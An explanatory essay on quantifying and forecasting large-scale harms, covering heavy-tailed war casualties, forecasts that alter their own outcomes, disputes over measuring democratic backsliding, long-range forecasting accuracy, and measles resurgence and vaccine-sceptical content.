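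But failing to detect a decline doesn't show that there hasn't been one, because a test could easily miss a real change with so few enormous wars to study. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, looked at the whole range of war sizes instead of only the extremes, and found evidence of a shift towards smaller wars, most likely around 1950. Typical wars may well have become less deadly, but the chance of a gigantic war, which matters more for expected harm, remains unknown.

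### A limit of eight billion

An obvious reply is that no war can kill more people than there are, so the mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb accept this and build it into their method. They convert each death toll y to a stretched value, z. If H is the world's population, and the cut-off for the smallest wars is negligible, the conversion is approximately

z = −H × ln(1 − y/H)

Cirillo and Taleb estimate the mean death toll of wars by first rescaling the tolls so that they have no upper limit. With a population of 8 billion, a toll of 10 million barely changes, to 10.006 million, but 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion, and 8 billion becomes infinite. They fit the heavy tail to the rescaled values, then convert back to get a finite mean. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which includes a chapter on this work, reports that the estimated mean is likely to be at least three times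 the average of the recorded conflicts.

The limit makes the mean finite without making it easy to estimate. These are the averages for the simple power law above, starting at 1,000 deaths, if no war can kill more than 8 billion people:

| α | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 17,000 |
| 0.7 | 390,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 million |
| 0.4 | 23 million |

The average changes by a factor of about 60 across the range that Cirillo and Taleb found, 0.4 to 0.7. That uncertainty is about as large as the uncertainty about how often reactors have large early releases, and it comes on top of the uncertainty about how often wars begin.

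Half of the 5.7 million in the row for 0.5 comes from wars that kill every person alive. Under the formula, about one war in 2,800 would do so. Nobody has any data on wars of that size. Armies might run out of soldiers or the will to fight long before then, and the formula would then exaggerate the danger. Nuclear or biological weapons might make the largest wars likelier than past wars suggest. A statistician can choose between these possibilities only by making assumptions about weapons and politics that can't be tested against past wars.

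### When people act on a forecast

The earlier example left out any effect of the forecasts on the wars themselves. Governments pay for warnings because they hope to prevent some of the violence or limit the damage. Suppose they act on all 34 warnings in that example and prevent half of the onsets that would have followed. Only 3.8% of the warnings would then come true, instead of 7.5%, and the model would appear to catch only 67% of onsets instead of 80%, because the ones it missed would still happen. If governments prevented every onset they were warned about, no warning would come true and the model would have missed every war that broke out, so its record would look like that of a worthless model.

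When a country receives mediators and stays at peace, nobody can test whether war would have broken out without them, whereas an engineer who replaces a suspect valve can test the old one to see whether it would have failed.

Forecasters often don't know which warnings people acted on, though it would help if they did. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders, states that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, but that political sensitivities usually prevent PRIO from finding out how. An exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to build the forecasts into the agency's decisions automatically, as far as feasible. If a fixed level of forecast risk triggered the release of money, researchers could compare places just above that level with places just below it. These places would be similar apart from the money, so any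 later difference between them would be evidence of its effect.

Forecasts can also bring about what they predict, and bank runs are the standard example. Suppose 100 people have each deposited €1,000 in a bank. The bank has €20,000 in cash and loans worth €90,000, so it can eventually repay everyone. But the loans would fetch only €50,000 in a hurried sale. If all the depositors demand their money at once, the first 70 get it and the other 30 get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw their money should therefore withdraw hers too, even if she knows the bank is sound. A prediction of a run can cause one if enough people believe it, or expect others to believe it.

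In real bank runs, it is hard to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the bank's underlying trouble. In March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, after the bank had just announced a large loss and some investors had urged the companies they backed to get their money out.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can sometimes allow for its own effect. Suppose a country has a 40% chance of civil war if nobody publishes a forecast, and that a more alarming forecast brings more mediation. If the published probability is q, let the actual probability become

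0.40 − 0.6q

If a forecaster publishes a probability of 40%, people react and the probability falls to 16%, which makes her forecast wrong. If she publishes 25%, the probability falls to 25% and her forecast is right. To find that number, she has to know how strongly people will react, which is at least as hard to estimate as the original risk.

More than one forecast of a bank run may prove accurate, because depositors can react to the forecast itself. If a trusted analyst puts the chance of a run at 2%, depositors may stay calm and leave their money in the bank. If she puts it at 95%, they may rush to withdraw it and cause the run she predicted. American bank supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly to avoid setting off runs, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how good the ratings are.

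## Democratic decline: measuring the decay of institutions

A military coup happens on a known date, but elected leaders can dismantle a democracy without one. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that takeovers by the executive accounted for about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and about 90% in more recent years. The Political Instability Task Force's six-point rule detects abrupt state failure, but it would miss a country that lost one point a year for ten years.

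### From expert opinions to an index

The largest project that tracks slower declines is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), it involves over 4,200 scholars and country experts. V-Dem mostly asks them narrow questions, such as how much violence there was at an election. Each possible answer has a written definition, and five to ten experts usually answer each question for a given country and year.

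V-Dem's experts often disagree by nearly a whole point on a four- or five-point scale, partly because some mark more strictly than others. V-Dem uses a statistical measurement model to correct for this. Suppose the true state of a country's elections corresponds to 2.4, and two experts both see it that way. The lenient one answers "3" for anything above 2.0 and the strict one only for anything above 2.8, so the first answers "3" and the second answers "2". The model estimates each expert's cut-offs from the pattern of their answers, and gives less weight to experts whose answers tend to move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'. It produces a best estimate and a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold. The interval is generally wider when experts disagree more.

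Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, explain how V-Dem combines the answers into its Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The index has five components: suffrage, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Only the first two rest on facts that need little judgement. The index is halfway between the weighted average of the components and their product. If every component scores 0.9, the weighted average is 0.9, the product is 0.59 and the index is about 0.75. Because of the multiplication, letting everybody vote can't fully make up for banning the opposition. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index also covers the rule of law and the checks that courts and parliaments place on the executive.

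V-Dem researchers date declines by identifying episodes of "autocratization", their word for any move away from democracy, whatever the starting level. In the standard version of their method, an episode begins when the Electoral Democracy Index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the index recovers by a set amount or stops falling for five years.

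A country that loses 0.01 a year therefore joins the list in its tenth year of decline, but its start date is recorded as the first year. Anyone who checked the list in the fifth year would not have found the country there. A forecaster who tests her model against these start dates is testing whether it can detect a decline that V-Dem itself could not have reported at the time.

### Has democracy declined?

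Nord and colleagues count 44 autocratizing countries in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Ten were new to the list, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). If 34 of the 179 countries were already autocratizing, about 7% of the other 145 started that year, more than three times the Task Force's base rate for serious instability.

These counts rely heavily on expert judgement. In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at indicators that require little judgement.

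| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| Ruling parties losing elections | More often from 1980 to 2000, no clear trend since |
| Winner's vote share in presidential elections | Generally falling since 1980 |
| Opposition parties legal and on the ballot (0 to 1) | Up from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, stable since |
| Leaders trying to evade term limits | 60 of 234 cases from 2000 to 2018, no clear trend |
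| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng combined 12 indicators into an index that generally kept rising after 2000, while the expert-based indices declined. When they weighted countries by population, their index fell from about 2018, but this result depended heavily on India and China.

They suggested that the experts' standards had changed. News coverage of democratic backsliding had grown quickly, and many of the experts lived in the United States, where they had reason to worry about their own democracy. Their argument comes down to a sum:

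Change in average score = real change + change in the experts' shared standards

V-Dem's model can correct for one expert being stricter than another, but if all the experts on a country become stricter together, the country's score falls and the credible interval stays as narrow as before. Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model probably couldn't adjust for this.

Little and Meng also considered whether leaders now attack democracy in ways that are harder to count. They were sceptical, because leaders who had become better at tilting the system should be winning more elections, and they weren't. This is a good argument but not conclusive, since leaders may cheat because they have become unpopular. If leaders used to lose 30% of elections without cheating, and today's would lose 50% without cheating but 30% with it, the rate of defeat would not have changed. Little and Meng acknowledged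 this possibility but knew of no evidence for it.

In their reply, Knutsen and colleagues tested for "bad-vibes bias", a general gloom among experts that should lower scores nearly everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, only 32 countries clearly declined on the Electoral Democracy Index, while 11 clearly improved and more than 100 did neither. Scores fell most often for matters such as censorship and the repression of civil society, and least often for elections. Experts can also revise their old ratings, so growing pessimism should have led some to lower their scores for earlier years. Fewer than 1.4% changed any rating in 2019 or later, and those who did were not systematically more negative.

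The differences between countries are stronger evidence than the test of revisions. They make a large, uniform shift in experts' standards unlikely, though a small one could still have turned the overall result into a decline, and a shift might affect only countries that are often in the news. The test of revisions would not detect experts who became stricter without noticing and left their old ratings alone. Their ratings would show a false trend, whereas experts who revised their past ratings to match their stricter standards would not create one.

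Knutsen and colleagues also criticised the objective indicators. Two people coding the same election for one of the datasets agreed only 83% of the time on average. In 43% of country-years, at least a quarter of the 12 indicators were missing. The lowest five steps on the seven-step scale of legislative competition describe places where the opposition won no seats, so a government can badly damage democracy before its country loses a point. Term limits are also an ambiguous indicator, because President Correa of Ecuador removed them to seek a third term while President Erdoğan of Turkey adopted them as he centralised power.

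Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that it had documented 17 years of gradual decline, and that the disagreement came from the range of indicators each side used. That explanation seems at least partly right. Ruling parties could be losing as many elections as ever while courts and newspapers grow weaker, and whether that counts as a decline in democracy depends on the definition. Little and Meng (2024) note in their response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that everybody agrees some countries are backsliding.

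*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, used easily observed features of countries to predict what the expert-based scores should be, in order to separate a real decline from a shift in the experts' standards. It found some backsliding, but it began later and was milder than some of the original indices showed. This result falls between the two sides' positions, although the method can't detect a decline that leaves no observable trace.

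A more direct test would be to show experts the same description of an imaginary country every few years. If their ratings of it fell, their standards must have changed. Since 2020, V-Dem has also asked new recruits to rate selected years going back to 1900, and their ratings could provide further evidence. Changing standards would be a poor explanation for the published decline if recruits who rate 2005 and 2025 together see one as large.

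According to Nord and colleagues, V-Dem's global average for liberal democracy is now 10% below its 2012 peak, and the fall has been statistically significant since 2020. This answers earlier critics, who said the fall was within the margin of error, but not Little and Meng's objection, because the uncertainty intervals don't allow for a shift in judgment that all the experts share.

Measures of American democracy in 2025 could differ widely depending on how much weight they gave to elections. Nord and colleagues call the speed of the country's decline unprecedented in modern history, and their score for the legislature's power to restrain the president fell by a third in one year. But they found the electoral parts of American democracy stable, so an index based mainly on elections would have barely changed.

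### When did American democracy fail?

V-Dem also sorts countries into regime types, and in 2025 the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. An analyst who defines failure as losing that status has one American case in half a century, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. If she defines it as ceasing to be a democracy of any kind, she has no cases in that time.

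Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, provides more frequent readings. Since 2017 it has asked colleagues at American universities to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating never fell below 60 until the end of Joe Biden's presidency. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025 and 53 in April. It was 54 in September, 58 around the new year, 57 in February and March 2026, and 60 in July.

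| Failure means a rating | First failure | Separate failures, 2017 to July 2026 | Base rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 60 | February 2025 | 1 | 11% |
| below 58 | February 2025 | 2 | 21% |
| below 55 | April 2025 | 1 | 11% |
| below 50 | none | 0 | 0% |

The second failure in the "below 58" row comes from a one-point dip, which could easily be chance in a survey of a few hundred people. The count also depends on the choice of publication. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) gave the initial winter rating as 60 instead of 58. With that figure, the "below 60" row would have two failures as well.

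### Forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead

Almost nobody has tested the long-range forecasts that slow decline calls for, because researchers have to wait decades for the results. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his studies of expert political judgement, asked forecasters about slow-moving political variables over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

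One set of questions asked whether each of about 20 countries would declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test explosion. The other set, asked only in 1997, covered 40 possible secessions and border changes. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Topic | Years ahead | Base rate only | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
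| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The "base rate only" column is hard to beat because it uses the frequencies that occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. Experts on nuclear proliferation still beat it comfortably at 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

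Experts on borders did no better than other well-educated forecasters. Both groups' errors were about a third lower than the base-rate forecast's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. Tetlock and colleagues project that forecasts looking slightly more than 50 years ahead would be no better than answering 50% to every question.

The evidence for long-range skill is real but limited. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear result depends on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also chose slow-changing variables to give forecasters a fair chance. The answer scale had no step between 0 and 10%, so it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, and 65% of all answers were zero.

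Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew longer. If the risk is constant at f per period, the risk over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Someone who gives 10%, 15% and 20% for the same periods has either forgotten to add up the risk over time or believes that the danger will fade, and we can't tell which from her estimates alone.

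None of Tetlock and colleagues' questions concerned democracy. They suggest that proliferation was easier to forecast than border changes because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering. Democratic decline is probably more like border changes. If so, a ten-year forecast could help to rank countries by risk, but a 25-year forecast would add little to the base rate, which itself depends on where the analyst sets the cut-off for decline.

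The study also shows how much the scoring of catastrophe forecasts can depend on a single event. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better, but one attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking.

### Forecasting an index or an act

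The main practical tool is to replace "Will democracy decay?" with a question that has a clear resolution criterion, such as a rating on the V-Dem democracy index. A public forecasting platform such as Metaculus could ask, "Will V-Dem's 2031 report class the United States as a liberal democracy?" The question has to name the edition because V-Dem recalculates its scores for all past years every year. Another problem with long-range forecasts, noted by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is that a variable may no longer be reliably measured when the answer is due. A question written in 2015 about a country's 2025 score on Polity, another well-known democracy index, might have had no answer, because researchers assessing the evidence in 2023 found that Polity's data stopped in 2018.

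Bright Line Watch asks its experts to predict how their profession will rate American democracy in the future. In September 2025 they expected it to decline further by 2027, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025). The next rating was higher than earlier forecasts, and by July 2026 it had reached 60. The experts have so far been too pessimistic, though their forecast for 2027 may still prove correct.

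These forecasts are partly circular, since political scientists make the predictions and also supply the ratings being predicted. If they became gloomier, their predictions of lower ratings would come true even if nothing else had changed. Asking the public wouldn't help much, because Democrats rate American democracy under Trump lower than the experts do and Republicans rate it higher, as American Values' *US Democracy Is Backsliding, 3 Separate Reports Say* notes. Experts who answered the winter survey a week apart may also have been reacting to different news, because the survey overlapped with an American military strike in Venezuela and a large deployment of federal personnel at home, as Bright Line Watch (2026) notes.

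The other way is to ask about concrete acts. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch's experts thought that if the government announced a particular investigation, charges would probably follow but a conviction was unlikely. A forecaster can treat this like a reactor accident sequence. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance of an investigation, an 80% chance of charges if there is one and a 10% chance of conviction if there are charges:

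0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04

Court records will show whether each step happened, so researchers can score the forecasts within a few years. But the 4% chance of conviction leaves out most of the harm. There is a 40% chance of charges, and a defendant who wins may still have spent two years fighting the case and her savings on lawyers, and other critics may decide to keep quiet. Forecasting the charges as well would help, but officials can switch to audits, dismissals or other pressure that nobody wrote a question about.

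Analysts could ask about dozens of different acts, but they would then have to combine the answers, and ten minor abuses may matter less than one ignored court ruling. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) warns that event-based indicators are hard to aggregate for comparisons between countries.

Concrete questions are most useful when a deadline is close. Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed 492 political scientists in October 2026, before the midterm elections, amid fears that the federal government would interfere or that Trump would again claim fraud. Observers will know within weeks of the vote whether officials refused to certify results, but it will take longer to know whether the elections weakened American institutions.

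An indicator can also become less accurate once people know about it. Some researchers look for election fraud in the second digits of official vote counts, because people who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Knutsen and colleagues point out that once officials learn of the test, they can randomise the digits. The test would then detect less fraud even if officials were committing more.

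### Harm without an agreed unit

Suppose that everyone accepted V-Dem's scores. An analyst would still have to turn a fall in the index into an amount of harm, and Nord and colleagues' own figures show how much depends on what she counts. They average the same scores in four ways:

| Each country counts according to | World average is back to | Fall from its peak |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (all count equally) | 1995 | 10% since 2012 |
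| population | 1978 | 30% since 2003 |
| territory | 1989 | not given |
| size of its economy | its lowest level in over 50 years | over 36% since 2000 |

Weighting by population seems the most sensible of these for measuring harm to people, but it can reverse a ranking. If a country of 5 million people falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and one of 200 million falls from 0.40 to 0.38, the first fall is 15 times as large. Weighted by population, the second is nearly three times as large, but it may be too small for V-Dem's experts to detect reliably.

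The multiplication also assumes that equal falls in the score do equal harm. A fall of 0.1 might mean that a healthy democracy's public broadcaster becomes timid, or that a harsh regime starts torturing the few opponents it used to tolerate. V-Dem designed its index to measure how democratic a country is, not how much people suffer when the score changes.

Analysts can count some of the consequences of democratic decline, such as journalists in jail or deaths in custody. They could add money lost to corruption and deaths in other disasters that a weakened state fails to prevent. But this total would leave out the loss of the right to remove a government, which many people consider a serious harm even under a competent ruler. Others value that right mainly for its results, and would see little harm in losing it if the results stayed good. Economists sometimes value things that have no market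 by asking people what they would pay to keep them. For this right, the answers would depend on people's incomes, and probably on whether they had voted for the government in power.

A 20% chance of a 0.1-point drop on the Liberal Democracy Index is an expected loss of 0.02 points, but political scientists have no agreed rate for converting points into deaths.

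## Falling vaccination: tracing deaths to a change in belief

For measles, epidemiologists can convert a change in the vaccination rate into a number of deaths. If parents lose confidence in a vaccine, fewer children get it, outbreaks grow, and some of the children who catch the disease die. Researchers can study each of these steps separately. They can also write down a damage function, a rule that gives the amount of harm for each level of some condition, in this case the share of people vaccinated.

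### The herd-immunity threshold

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects only R0 × (1 − v) others. Outbreaks fade if that number is below 1, which requires

v > 1 − 1/R0

The right-hand side is the herd-immunity threshold. If R0 for measles is 12, the threshold is 91.7%. Vaccination coverage has to be a little higher than that, because two doses of the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) are only 97% effective against measles. At coverage c, each case infects

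R = 12 × (1 − 0.97c)

This gives 0.94 at 95% coverage and 1.41 at 91%. At 95%, one imported case leads to about 17 cases on average before the outbreak dies out. At 91%, the tenth round of infections alone has about 30 cases, and the outbreak keeps growing until too few people are left to infect or health officials stop it. A four-point fall in coverage has such a large effect because it increases the unprotected share of the population by half, from about 8% to nearly 12%.

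The R0 of measles is uncertain. Kumar and Lo (2026), in *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era*, put it between 10 and 20. If it is 18, each case infects 1.41 others on average even at 95% coverage, and outbreaks fade only above 97.4%. Yet in the 2019–20 school year, American kindergartens had 95.2% coverage and the country had been officially free of measles for about two decades. Either R0 is usually closer to 12, or quarantines and emergency vaccination were helping to contain outbreaks.

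The formula also assumes that vaccinated and unvaccinated people are spread evenly. Suppose 90% of a state's children attend schools with 98% coverage and the other 10% attend schools with 68%. The state average of 95% looks safe, but if the two groups never meet, each case infects on average 0.6 others in the first group and 4.1 in the second. This is why PAHO (2025), the Pan American arm of the World Health Organization, asks for 95% coverage in every community.

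Real outbreaks are concentrated in a few places. In 2025 the United States had more measles cases than in any year since it eliminated the disease, but Kumar and Lo note that fewer than 1% of its counties had 20 or more. *Measles and public health* gave Texas counties risk scores with a mean of 45.3 and a median of 1.04, so a few counties account for nearly all the risk. Clustering can also contain an outbreak, because even after the virus has infected most of the unvaccinated children in one town, hardly anyone in the next may be susceptible. A national average can therefore understate the danger of an outbreak or overstate how far it would spread.

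### A 25-year projection

Kiang, Bubar and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US*, simulated measles, rubella, polio and diphtheria in every American state. In their model, travellers bring infections home from abroad, and what happens next depends largely on how many people around them are immune. These are the results for measles:

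| Vaccination, compared with the 2004–2023 average | Cases over 25 years | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% higher | 5,800 | 3,100 to 19,400 |
| Unchanged | 851,300 | 381,300 to 1.3 million |
| 10% lower | 11.1 million | 10.1 to 12.1 million |
| 50% lower | 51.2 million | 49.7 to 52.5 million |

With vaccination unchanged, measles became endemic (permanently established) in 83% of the simulations, after an average of 20.9 years. *Measles may be making a comeback in the U.S.* (Savchuk, 2025), an interview for Stanford Medicine, reports the model's estimate of 2,550 deaths in this scenario. If all routine childhood vaccination fell by half, the four diseases together would kill about 159,200 people.

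The intervals are narrow when vaccination is far below the threshold, because large epidemics are almost certain. Chance matters much more nearer the threshold. When vaccination was halved, for example, polio became endemic in only 56% of simulations. The average was 4.3 million cases, but the interval ran from 4 cases to 21.5 million.

Some assumptions make the projections too low. The researchers set R0 at 12, which they consider conservative, and did not let infections cross state lines. Others make the projections too high. AJMC (2025), a medical news outlet, notes that the model leaves out emergency vaccination and changes in behaviour during outbreaks. The model also omits the tendency of unvaccinated people to mix with one another.

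### Measles in 2025 and 2026

The projections came out in April 2025. On 17 November 2026, PAHO withdrew measles elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia, a year after Canada lost it. A country loses this status when the same lineage of the virus circulates for at least 12 months. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) dates the start of the American outbreak to 20 January 2025, so the United States met that criterion in January 2026. But the average simulation took about 21 years to reach endemic measles.

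This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the model's test differed from PAHO's. The model counted measles as endemic when each case infected at least one other on average over 12 months, according to Scientific American's *See the Dramatic Consequences of Vaccination Rates Teetering on a ‘Knife’s Edge’*. A chain of infections that survives by moving from state to state would meet PAHO's test, but the model had no such chains. Losing the status also doesn't mean that measles will stay permanently. Canada declared its outbreak over in October 2026, though it needs 12 months without transmission to regain the status.

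Parkinson (2026) reports in *Measles Update* that the United States had 6,943 confirmed measles cases in 2026 up to 3 December, after 2,289 in all of 2025. The total for the two years already exceeds the 5,800 cases projected by the model over 25 years if vaccination rises by 5%. These counts are little help in judging which of the other scenarios is closest, because if measles becomes endemic after 20 years, most cases may come late in the period.

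The recent figures are a better test of the model's assumption about how deadly measles is. Its projection for unchanged vaccination implies 3 deaths and 200 hospital admissions per 1,000 cases. In 2026 the United States has recorded about 2 deaths and 110 admissions per 1,000. *United States and Mexico Lose Measles Elimination Status Amid Continued Outbreaks* (Texas Border Business, 2026) reports 82 deaths among 58,213 cases across the Americas, or 1.4 per 1,000. This part of the damage function therefore seems accurate to within a factor of about two. However, death rates differ greatly between groups. PAHO (2026) reports that 22 of the 29 people who died of measles in the region in 2025 were Indigenous.

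Even a count of measles deaths depends on a rule for which deaths to include. In early December 2026 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 12 deaths for the year, while the states counted at least 15. *US CDC reports 12 measles-related deaths in 2026, Wisconsin records fourth fatality* (2026) attributes the difference to the CDC's decision to use national mortality statistics instead of the states' figures. Officials are now writing a standard definition of a measles-associated death. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in the calculation.

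### Vaccine stories on Facebook

None of this explains why people refuse a vaccine. One of the most detailed attempts to measure the effect of what people read concerns COVID-19. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much 13,206 links had changed Americans' intentions to get vaccinated. (Duncan Watts also helped to design Music Lab.) Their method combined two quantities:

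Impact of a story = number of people who saw it × average change in intention among those people

They estimated the change in people's intention to get vaccinated from experiments with 18,725 participants. Experiments can separate a story's effect from the distrust its readers already had. Researchers also use them to study persuasion by AI systems. The team couldn't test every link, so they predicted the effects of the rest using machine learning and ratings from the public. Stories that implied the vaccine was dangerous to health tended to reduce intention the most. The team then used Facebook's data to measure how widely the links had spread among its roughly 233 million American users.

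Falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged were more persuasive per view than unflagged stories, but far fewer people saw them. *Study*, an article from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, reports that flagged content lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged sceptical content lowered them by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. Much of the unflagged content was accurate but misleading. More than 50 million users saw a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. That story received over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined.

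Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false story dissuades 2% of the million people who see it from vaccination, and a true story about a rare vaccine death dissuades 0.5% of the 50 million who see it. The false story dissuades 20,000 people and the true one 250,000. A platform that removed every falsehood would therefore reduce the number of people dissuaded by less than a tenth. To prevent the rest, it would have to restrict accurate news or persuade editors to say how rare such deaths are.

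The study estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have had the vaccine if they had not seen the sceptical content, according to VaccineNation, a site that summarises vaccine research. A fall of 2.28 percentage points in intention to vaccinate among 233 million users is 5.3 million people, so the estimate implies that a little over half of the changed intentions became changed behaviour. The total could be too low because the study covered links but not other kinds of post. It could be too high if the stories mainly reached people who had already decided to refuse, or if later stories affect a person less than the first.

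Estimating the deaths that would result from those 3 million people would take another model, and the estimate would depend heavily on their ages, since COVID-19 is far more dangerous to an 80-year-old than to a 20-year-old. The result still wouldn't apply to measles, because parents deciding whether to give a baby a familiar vaccine may react differently from adults considering a new one for themselves.

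### Which cause to blame

The estimate of 3 million is an example of counterfactual attribution, which comes down to a subtraction:

Harm due to the cause = actual harm − harm without the cause

Nobody can observe the second quantity, and it depends on what would have taken the cause's place. If the Tribune had not published its story, another newspaper might have reported the same death.

Belief is also only one reason children miss vaccinations. Worldwide, coverage with a first dose of measles vaccine fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021, according to *A health and economic evaluation of the spatial spillover effect*. The pandemic had disrupted routine immunisation, so some of the children who missed a dose presumably had willing parents who could not get an appointment. In Canada, surveys suggest that the vast majority of parents still support childhood vaccination. An immunologist quoted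 in CNN's *Canada is poised to lose its measles elimination status* blames interrupted health care and lenient exemption rules in some provinces as well as misinformation. Policy can raise coverage whatever parents believe. Kumar and Lo note that vaccination increased in American states that banned nonmedical exemptions.

Kindergarten vaccination coverage in the United States fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.7% in 2023–24, before Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary, and had fallen only another 0.3 points by 2025–26. CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* links the rise in American cases to declining vaccination under Kennedy, but his time in office can't explain the first drop. His earlier campaigning may have contributed to it, since he has spread doubts about measles vaccines for years. The effect of his time in office may not show yet, because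 American children get their first dose at 12 to 15 months, so many of the parents who refuse it in 2026 won't affect the kindergarten figures until about 2030.

Sometimes the cause is neither current belief nor access. *A Change in Vaccine Efficacy and Duration of Protection* (Gambhir, Clark and colleagues, 2015) attributed rising whooping cough in the United States to changes in how well the vaccine worked and how long its protection lasted. In Japan, where measles has also returned, *Importation-Driven Measles Resurgence and the Fragility of Elimination, Japan, 2024–2026* (Yuji, Yuji and Adachi, 2026) found a median patient age of 26 and pointed to people who had grown up between successive changes in vaccination policy.

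Thresholds also make it hard to divide deaths among causes, even when an analyst knows exactly how much each cause lowered coverage. Suppose distrust and clinic closures each lower coverage by one percentage point, taking it from 96% to 94%. Each measles case then infects an average of 1.06 other people, and a large epidemic follows. Removing either cause would have left coverage at 95%, where outbreaks fade. Under the counterfactual rule, distrust and the closures are each responsible for nearly all the deaths, so their shares add up to nearly 200%.

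If coverage instead falls from 95% to 91%, with each cause responsible for two points, removing just one cause leaves each case infecting an average of 1.17 others. Outbreaks would still grow, though more slowly. A government that fixed only the clinics might conclude that access had hardly mattered. The counterfactual shows what a particular remedy would achieve with everything else unchanged, but not how much of the harm to attribute to each cause.

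### Forecasting deaths and forecasting coverage

A forecast of measles deaths multiplies the deaths expected at each level of vaccination coverage by the probability of that level, then adds the results. Disease models estimate the damage function, which is how much harm to expect at each level. *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies on Measles Outbreaks in Texas*, for example, simulates outbreaks with each county's reported coverage, then with coverage 5% higher and 5% lower, but does not estimate how likely each of these is. Kiang and colleagues' scenarios also assume vaccination levels rather than predict them.

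The estimated number of measles cases varies far more between vaccination scenarios than within one. If vaccination stays the same, the top of the uncertainty interval is about 3.4 times the bottom. The central estimate with 10% less vaccination is about 1,900 times as large as the one with 5% more.

Past coverage is only a weak guide to future coverage. American kindergarten coverage fell by about 0.6 points a year from 2019–20 to 2023–24, then by about 0.15 points a year until 2025–26. Ten more years at the earlier pace would bring coverage to about 86%, and ten more at the later pace would bring it to about 91%. In a population vaccinated at those rates, each case would infect about 2.0 others at 86% coverage and about 1.4 at 91%. A new exemption law or a frightening outbreak could make both extrapolations wrong.

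To see how much this matters, assume that measles kills 3 in every 1,000 patients in all of the model's scenarios. The deaths over 25 years would then be about 17 with 5% more vaccination, 2,550 with no change and 33,000 with 10% less. The probabilities here are invented:

| Chance of 5% more | Chance of no change | Chance of 10% less | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 5,100 |
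| 20% | 60% | 20% | 8,200 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 14,300 |

Epidemiologists have no special knowledge of those chances, which depend on elections, court rulings and what parents tell each other. And over a period this long, the forecasts of Tetlock's experts on borders were barely more accurate than the base rate.

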